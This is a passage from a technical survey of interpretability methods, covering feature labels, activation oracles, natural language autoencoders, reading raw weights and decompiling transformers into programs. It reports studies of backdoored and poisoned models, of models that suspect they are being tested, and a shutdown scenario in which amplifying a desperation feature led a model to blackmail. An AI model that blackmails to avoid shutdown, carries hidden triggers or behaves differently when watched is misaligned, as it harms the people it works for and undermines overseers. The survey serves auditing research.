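A judge that tested the label on more passages from the top row would find that it fits 95% of them. Over all the activations, the label fits only 0.02 × 95% + 0.18 × 30% + 0.80 × 5%, or about 11%. If the average activations in the three rows are 9, 6 and 2, weighting by strength raises this to only about 20%. "A result given as two numbers" would be a much better label, but a labeller that saw only the top row would have no reason to choose it.

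The remedy is to draw examples from the whole range of activations, both to write the label and to test it. Lin and colleagues describe how Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do something similar for single weights, inspecting examples from several bands of effect size. Sampling the whole range may show that no short label covers all of it. If a neuron's weaker activations are mixed in meaning, an accurate description gives both a label and the range in which it holds.

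### Intruder detection

Intruder detection doesn't need a label. The judge sees, say, four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the judge does much better than that over many trials, the activating passages have something recognisable in common.

This test measures how coherent the passages are, so it can't show that a particular label is true. If the four passages are match reports and the fifth is a recipe, the judge will find the recipe easily, and the score would be the same even if someone had labelled the feature "sports injuries". The passages may also share a topic while the feature responds to something else in them, such as past-tense verbs. A low score is ambiguous too, because the feature may follow a regular pattern that the judge misses.

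Intruder detection helps researchers decide which features are worth labelling. Running it separately on strong, medium and weak activations also shows roughly the activation strength at which a feature stops being coherent.

### What switches a feature on and what it causes

A label based on the passages that activate a feature describes what switches the feature on, which may differ from how it affects the model's output. A feature that activates on "green" might help the model produce the word "green", help it write a colour code, or have no effect on the answer.

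Output-based descriptions explain a feature by its effect on the model's output rather than by the inputs that activate it. In its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a table with one row per token to get a score for each possible next token. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the same table shows which tokens the feature promotes directly. This method misses any effects the feature has through later features.

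Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives an example in which both kinds of description fail. The prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features respond to similar passages, all about green, and both directly promote tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

The researchers then used the TWERA ranking of connections to see which later features each one affects. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The feature that had no effect connects mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. If this is its function, it should matter when someone asks for the hex code for green, and inhibiting it did change that answer from 00FF00 (green)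 to 0000FF (blue).

For a larger test, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked alike, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

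| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating passages alone were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike. Comparing the additions is more useful. Adding later features helped several times as much as adding promoted tokens, which hardly helped. Even the best score was far from perfect, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

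The distinction matters when choosing which feature to monitor. The same researchers studied features related to desperation in a staged scenario where an AI assistant can use blackmail to try to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of several similar-looking features connected to later features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature, but not the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

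### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this text positive?" or "What is the assistant's goal?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to explain. The question contains a placeholder token for every activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the vector *v* to the residual stream *h* at the placeholder:

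*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The formula rescales *v* to that length, so the oracle can take vectors from any layer.

Researchers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the model has received an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that instruction. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle gets the activations from a stretch of text and predicts the 1 to 20 tokens before or after it. These last examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

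An activation oracle can answer correctly without having found anything interesting. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this problem, known as text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

To avoid the problem, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that the text did not contain. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. With the three open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was right 35% of the time. They also tested 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word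 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Oracles extract some information that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, although their knowledge was brittle and they scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions.

An activation oracle's wrong answers look like its right ones. Oracles aren't trained to express doubt, so they usually give an answer even when the activations contain none. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and others at Anthropic, who trained their own oracles in 2026, found that simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about an exchange on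 bypassing electronic locks, replied with an invented story about a memorable brand name. Training an oracle on the suspect model may also cause problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor often doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into a vector. If the new vector is close to the original, the text must carry much of the same information. The measure of success is

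fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

To start training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and writes down what a language model would need to keep track of to continue them. The verbaliser learns to produce these notes from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the notes. After this step, the reconstructions explain roughly 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

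Reinforcement learning then raises the figure to 60–80%. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector and learns to favour those that give better reconstructions, while the reconstructor continues to learn from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting style. In early experiments without the starting examples, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

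This procedure doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, so the researchers needed separate tests. They first tested whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

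They also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and replaced related words throughout the description, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

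In a third check, they compared descriptions with an attribution graph. Claude Opus 4.6 had used a calculator rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that. The graph supported this, because a feature for answers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran and outweighed the calculator's result.

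Statements about what a model believes are harder to check. The descriptions sometimes indicate that the model suspects it is being tested, even when it hasn't written so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote about being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions reflect a real suspicion. But in one evaluation, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. The flagging rate is therefore better for comparing situations than for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

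### Why false descriptions can reconstruct well

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

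The 75% figure overstates the problem somewhat. A correct statement about a rhyme the model is planning would count as unsupported, because the rhyme isn't in the text yet. But the invented names are plainly wrong.

False claims can also help the reconstructor. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared error is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). Suppose the words "Korean history" lead to a vector with a similarity of 0.80, and adding the name of a king who isn't in the text raises this to 0.85. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The false claim increases the reward because it points the reconstructor towards the right region, perhaps by suggesting the right dynasty or style of writing.

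The descriptions can be informative and unreliable at once. Given only a description from one of the released autoencoders, a judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder on deliberately implausible claims. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a text can single out an activation without explaining it.

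More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, even though removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that extended training could hurt performance on some auditing tasks, although all of them improved at first.

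One proposed fix, from Lek and colleagues, is to reward descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it points either left or right rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the best single guess is no more accurate than before. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for this information. In three models, the new reward kept substantial gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, though it still doesn't require the claims to be true.

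Another approach tests claims individually. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction, then repeats the test with a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbaliser. A claim that helps only the original reconstructor is part of a private code between the two models, so readers shouldn't take it literally.

For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They based this advice on claims about the text, which they could check, and it may not apply as well to claims about the model's beliefs. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each vector. Its descriptions cover what a vector contains, not how the network computed it. An auditor can use them to find a hypothesis,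 but needs a circuit or an intervention to test it.

### Reading raw weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They put all 17,253 weights of each network into a prompt and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network played. Astra could not run code, but it identified all four games.

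Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They ran each of the four networks three times, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have used the weights rather than guessing from the rest of the prompt.

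The task is easier than it sounds because the first layer's weights show where things appeared on the board. Each network sees a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt gives the role of each channel, such as "agent" or "moving objects". The 500 inputs connect to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known square and a known kind of object. An input that is never active during training keeps its small starting weights, while the others grow. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the first layer as a heatmap with three lines of Python. The paddle in Breakout appears as a line along the bottom, and the maze in Pac-Man is easy to recognise.

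A few correct answers can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got three correct answers from a much smaller open model. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 50 of 132 runs (38%), compared with 17 of 116 runs (15%) on shuffled weights. The model gets some information from the weights, but not reliably.

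The Turing researchers trained networks on three games outside the original experiment to test whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to stay still. Astra found the nine holes in every run and named the game, but it incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. It did seem to be reading the layout, because an earlier version of the network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

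In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the asteroid's route well but failed to identify the ship's firing, and called the game Frogger in all three runs. The third game was a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three runs, Astra inferred this because the agent never leaves its row even though those actions have strong weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, saw a similar pattern when Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small image classifiers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures, the model correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it relied on the standard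 order. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos. It had calculated correctly from parts of the weights and filled in the rest from familiar datasets. Most of these results come from single runs.

### Looking for a poisoned model

Auditors want to find hidden behaviour without having to guess which input triggers it. Goworek and colleagues therefore gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of them poisoned to produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run code. The researchers also tried pairs of adapters.

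| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Probability of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor (best result) | 17 of 32 | 43% |

The probabilities are calculated as if each run were an independent coin toss. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many runs involved the same few models. Even under this assumption, 7 of 10 is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

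Astra never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the 10 successful runs, it identified the right model by noticing that some rare tokens had been trained in one model but still had their starting values in the other. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar limit in the MIT experiments. Astra had to tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered its users. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it succeeded all three times, which would happen one time in eight by chance.

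Astra did better when it could use code. Takehi and colleagues asked it to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without training it. According to Maier, Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, traced this to a direction that the MLPs of two layers write into the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from the weights. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights. It raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%. The edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. A run with half as many chances to test the model reached only 14.1%. This is still a good example of an explanation people can act on, but Astra found it through Python analysis and test runs, not by reading numbers alone.

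### Why Astra's Breakout network turned back into code

Language models can also write a network's weights. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write, in one reply, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The network scored 517 points. A network of the same design trained by trial and error scored 25, though Goworek and colleagues suspect that better training settings would have raised that score a great deal. In their own three runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks for a mirrored version of the game averaged 515, so it hadn't simply memorised an existing network.

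The Turing researchers then tried to recover a program from one of these networks. They gave the weights, the rules and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. Both could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

The two programs describe the same strategy. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

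An exact translation was possible because Astra designed a program first and then expressed it as weights. Only 815 of the weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, which makes its units behave like switches. Suppose a unit applies the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. With a weight of 500, incoming signals of 0.1 and 1 both give 1, so "if the signal is positive, move right" describes the unit completely. With a weight of 0.08, the same signals give about 0.008 and 0.08, and this difference reaches later layers.

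Trained networks are much more like the second case. A Breakout network that learned by trial and error has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. Each unit responds by degrees to many inputs, and there may be no short program to recover. The match in 49,189 states is excellent evidence about the network it was measured on, but little evidence about trained networks.

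Other results support the view that Astra translates programs into weights. A few months earlier, models could already write good game strategies in Python but not as networks. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and networks that scored about 31. No obvious program recognises handwritten digits, and Astra's networks classified only 50% of them correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit is right 82% of the time, and an ordinarily trained network is right 97% of the time. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write a digit classifier and likewise found that it used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

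Networks written this way could still be useful for testing interpretability methods, because their designer can state what every unit is for. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on anything harder. Decompiling a trained transformer is a different problem because nobody wrote a program for it.

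## Rewriting the network as a program or a formula

Turning a program into a transformer is easier than the reverse. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the steps a transformer can perform. A later tool, Tracr, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the compiled transformers contain only the components their programs need. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did the reverse, extracting RASP-like programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

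A program can cover inputs that a circuit doesn't. Suppose a model has to copy a list of numbers. The next number could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit for lists of ten needs a connection from every position to the output, and lists of twenty need another circuit. A program can replace all these connections with one instruction: find where the current number appeared before, and output the number that came after it. The instruction works for lists of any length. The program can also be tested by running it on new inputs and counting how often its output differs from the network's.

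### From weights to a program

Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, short for "decompiled RASP". Every program starts with two variables. One, *token*, records which symbol is at each position, and the other, *pos*, records the position itself. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1, so in an alphabet of a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). There are four main operations:

- *Select* scores pairs of positions. The score is *q*(*i*)ᵀ *A* *k*(*s*), where *q* and *k* are variables, *i* is the current position, *s* is the current or an earlier position, and *A* is a table of numbers.
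- *Aggregate* converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses them to average a variable over the text so far. Together with *select*, it does the work of an attention head.
- An *element-wise operation* applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- *Project* converts a variable into a score for each possible next token.

The first step is to rewrite the transformer without simplifying it. The residual stream is a sum, so the researchers can keep each term as a separate variable, one for each path information could have taken to reach it. For example, a head in the first layer becomes four *select* operations, because its query and key can each use the token or the position.

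The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors, can be made linear. Leaving out a tiny constant, the change for a vector *x* is

(*x* − mean) / (standard deviation of *x*) × γ + β → (*x* − mean) × γ′ + β

where γ and β are learned and γ′ is a new constant that doesn't depend on the input. Some networks can tolerate this change and others can't.

A one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, but a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. The program grows this quickly because each layer, with four heads and a separate MLP function for each input, multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. *Select* works on pairs of variables, so each head in the fourth layer needs 2,000², or four million, *select* operations.

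Huang and colleagues therefore prune as they go and never write out the full program. They first remove connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths, and then single *select* operations. Each connection has a gate, and training adjusts the gates to lower

KL divergence from the original model + λ × expected number of connections

where λ sets the price of a connection. In the first two stages, a removed connection supplies a learned constant, the same at every position, so it can't carry information about the input.

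The researchers then try to replace each remaining learned table or function with a simple, named one from a library, such as "the key equals the query", "the key is one position before the query" or "keep only the largest entry". They accept a replacement if it hardly changes the answers.

Finally, they measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original model agree at every position that counts. They require at least 90% and choose the shortest program that qualifies. This threshold is strict for long outputs. If disagreements were independent, a program that agreed on 99.8% of tokens would match only about 90% of 50-token sequences.

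### A program that copies a list

One of the extracted programs copies a list in which no number appears twice. The original model has two layers with one head each. In slightly simplified notation, the whole program is:

| Line | Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(query pos, key pos, key = query − 1)` | Find the preceding position |
| 2 | `a1 = aggregate(s1, token)` | Store the preceding token |
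| 3 | `s2 = select(query token, key a1, key = query)` | Find a position whose preceding token is the current one. At a marker, find the start of the list instead |
| 4 | `a2 = aggregate(s2, token)` | Copy the token from that position |
| 5 | `score1 = project(a2, output = input)` | Favour the copied token, unless it is a marker |
| 6 | `score2 = project(fixed scores)` | Slightly favour the end marker |
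| 7 | `prediction = softmax(score1 + score2)` | Turn the scores into probabilities |

Suppose the input is a start marker, the list 1, 3, 4, 2, and a separator. The program then produces one token at a time:

| Current token | Position found by line 3 | Token copied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | The one after the start marker | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The one after the first 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | The one after the first 3 | 4 | 4 |
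| 4 | The one after the first 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | The one after the first 2 | Separator | End marker |

In the last row, line 5 ignores the separator, so the small preference in line 6 determines the output. The numbers must not repeat because in a list like 1, 3, 1, 2, line 3 would find two positions that follow a 1, and the program would have no way to determine whether to output 3 or 2.

Lines 1 to 4 of the program show the mechanism the model uses to complete "Aunt" with "Sally". Attribution graphs leave this mechanism out. The program gave the same output as the model on 94% of test inputs.

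An even shorter program finds the most frequent letter in a string. It averages the tokens with equal weight, uses the frequencies as scores, and picks the letter with the highest score. For "obro", it picks o, which is twice as frequent as b or r. The 56-line program and the 16-million-line one both reduced to these three lines. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer models on this task from different random starting points. After pruning, the models had seven different wiring diagrams but all gave the same program. The program doesn't specify which head each model uses, which seems to be the only important difference between the models on this task.

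Some programs are more complex than their line counts suggest. Library functions replaced only 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP functions. The rest are still learned tables and functions, which someone has to interpret from heatmaps or sample inputs. The sorting program has five lines, but one contains a table of more than 22,000 entries, with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. The researchers had to inspect the table to see that it gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one.

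The replacements can also make a program less accurate. One program for counting upwards matched its model on 94% of inputs before the replacements and 86% after. Another, for finding the majority in three interleaved strings, fell from 92% to 80%. The most readable version of a program can therefore miss the 90% standard that an earlier version met.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if it was still at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs, and for each task they kept the model that generalised best. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as having correctly nested brackets, and the model had to list every symbol that could come next.

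| Type of task | Best model generalises to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithms were counting, sorting, three kinds of copying and three kinds of majority vote. The failures were copying a list with repeats, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and adding binary numbers.

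This pattern supports an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. Previous work had shown that such programs exist for these tasks, but not that trained models use them. In a blog post about the work, Bakalova (2026) points out that the models are all similar in size, so size doesn't explain why some are easier to interpret.

The failures are harder to interpret because the program has to match the model on long inputs as well as short ones, including inputs where the model makes erratic mistakes. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that, and required a match only on the shorter inputs. Three of the six then passed the layer-normalisation stage, on which decompilation depends. For the other three, almost nothing matched once layer normalisation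 was linear, even though the models were nearly always right on those inputs. The binary addition model, by contrast, was right on only half of the short inputs, so it hadn't learned a correct algorithm to extract.

Some failures seem to come from the method. The researchers decompiled models that handle brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not the model for depth 3, which was 100% accurate at every length. That model needed its original layer normalisation, which the method linearises. A failure therefore shows only that this procedure found no short D-RASP program matching the model, which might still have a short description in another language. However, most of the models they couldn't decompile stayed densely connected after pruning even with the original layer normalisation, so linearising it can't be the only problem.

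The link between whether a model generalises and whether it can be decompiled isn't strict either. The researchers trained ten models per task from different starting points. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, two could be decompiled although none generalised.

Programs for the same task can also differ. One copying model already performed almost perfectly after 3,300 training steps, and its program looked for the current and previous tokens in separate searches. By the end of training, the model used an MLP to combine three tokens before searching. Its accuracy had hardly changed, so tests of its answers alone would probably have missed the difference.

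The program for brackets nested up to 4 deep avoids the weight-sparse model's trouble with counting brackets in long lists. It also averages over the text, but it measures depth relative to the start marker's share of the text. After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The surplus of opening brackets is 1/4, the same as the start marker's share, so the depth is 1. In a longer text with the same depth, the surplus and the start marker's share are both smaller, but their ratio is unchanged.

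This work all used models with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that an entire large language model probably can't be rewritten as a short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms. They leave finding these to future work.

### Building a transformer that can become code

Another approach is to restrict the transformer from the start so that it is easy to convert into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer by ordinary methods, then automatically converted it into a readable program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues developed this idea into the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (2026).

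The Discrete Transformer keeps a growing list of separate numbers instead of a residual vector that every layer adds to. Each part of the network reads a few entries and appends its result, so values never overlap. An attention head can only copy one number from one position. Each small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. Early in training, the network reads a blend of possible inputs. The researchers gradually lower a temperature setting from 10 to 0.1, which forces each choice towards a single option.

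They then convert each part separately. For each attention head, they check whether it nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. They then work back from the output, substituting these descriptions until only the original inputs remain.

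For example, one network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If *x* is the current bit and *y* the previous one, the extracted code contains

*m* = 3.57 (*y* − 0.41)(*x* − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56*m* + 0.17*x* + 0.17*y*

after combining two heads that copy the same bit. Multiplying this out gives almost exactly *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. If both bits are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one is, the result is 1. The odd-looking constants come from the way the network divides the sum between its parts.

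Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and the extracted programs were perfect on 20 of them. An earlier method for recurrent networks, called MIPS, was perfect on 21. Unlike MIPS, the new method can also handle tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator. On five of these, the typical error was below 0.01. The worst failures were a magnetism task, with 2% accuracy, and a division task, with 67%. The researchers excluded tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

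The restrictions also influence which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally uses an MLP to calculate

*y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*)

When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number, which is also a correct solution. The architecture therefore affects which algorithm the network learns. This is useful for someone who wants a particular kind of algorithm, but it means that a program from a Discrete Transformer is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

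The design also gives up some abilities. Its attention heads copy one value at a time, so they can't average over a whole text in one step, which ordinary heads can do and the program for finding the most frequent letter relies on. Some tasks may therefore need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Symbolic regression also works on networks that weren't designed to be readable, as long as the part being described has few inputs and does something simple. PySR, a common tool for this, keeps a population of formulas, randomly alters and combines them, adjusts their constants, and favours those that are accurate and short. It measures length by counting a formula's numbers, variables and operations. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025), which uses PySR to approximate a trained particle-physics classifier, gives the example of 3*x*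 + *a*, which has a length of five because it contains 3, *x*, *a*, a multiplication and an addition.

PySR returns the best formula at each length and leaves the user to choose. Suppose part of a network has learned how a force depends on distance *r*, and it outputs 2.02, 0.49 and 0.13 at distances of 1, 2 and 4:

| Formula | Length | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.75 / *r* | 3 | 0.11 |
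| 2 / (*r* × *r*) | 5 | 0.0002 |
| *a* / (*r* × *r*) + *b* / *r* + *c*, with fitted constants | 11 | 0 |

The third formula is the natural choice because the error drops sharply there. The fourth fits these points perfectly, but only because its extra terms reproduce the network's small inaccuracies. A physicist would treat these inaccuracies as noise, but someone who wants to know exactly what the network computes needs to include them.

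Miles Cranmer and colleagues popularized the approach in 2020. They trained graph neural networks, which represent objects as points and their interactions as links, on data about moving particles. They then fitted formulas to the part of the networks that computed the effect of one particle on another. According to *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), this recovered known force laws and produced a new formula for the density of dark matter that was more accurate than models designed by hand.

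The network helps by dividing the problem. A particle's acceleration depends on a sum of forces from all the other particles, so a direct search has to find the formula for the force and the formula for combining forces at the same time. If there are 1,000 candidates for each, the search has a million pairs to consider. Once a network has learned the two functions in separate parts, a search can fit each part on its own and consider only 2,000 candidates.

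Tan and colleagues turned the approach into a general software package, SymTorch, that can fit formulas to any part of a network and then run the network with the formulas replacing that part. In tests on particles, SymTorch recovered the correct force law in all four systems: electric charges, springs, and repulsive forces proportional to 1/*r* and 1/*r*². Applying symbolic regression directly to the raw data failed.

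Part of this success comes from the network's design, which already assumes that forces act between pairs of particles. Other networks can predict well without containing the formula a scientist hopes to find. Tan and colleagues contrast their network with transformers that Vafa and others trained on the motion of planets in a 2025 study. Those transformers predicted orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different "laws" for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

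A formula can also be more accurate than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions are chaotic. The network predicted that path better than the formulas fitted to it did. But averaged over 200 new paths, the formulas had much lower errors, apparently because the network had learned rules of thumb that suited its single training example. The formulas did better because they behave differently from the network. That helps someone studying the Lorenz system, but it would mislead someone using the formulas to predict the network's mistakes.

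A whole network can also be built from pieces of formulas. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a network whose units are simple functions with adjustable constants. To represent 2 sin(*x*₁)*x*₂ + 1, for example, one unit computes the sine, another multiplies it by *x*₂, and the output step doubles the result and adds 1. Training sets unneeded units to exactly zero, and the method then selects one of several candidate formulas and rewrites it in a shorter form.

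Language models are much harder to describe this way because their layers work on vectors with thousands of entries. Tan and colleagues first compressed the vectors for an MLP layer to fewer dimensions, then fitted a formula for each output. Replacing one to seven layers with these formulas made a language model 2 to 19% faster and reduced its memory use by up to 18.7%. It also made the model's predictions worse, but compression alone did nearly as much damage, so the formulas added little error. The approach may be useful for speeding up a model, but it does much less to explain one, because the variables in the formulas are compressed directions that nobody has interpreted, unlike the distance *r* in a force law.

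## Testing whether the simple account is true

A formula, program or wiring diagram can give the same answers as a network without describing how the network reaches them. Researchers have several tests for this, here in rough order of strength:

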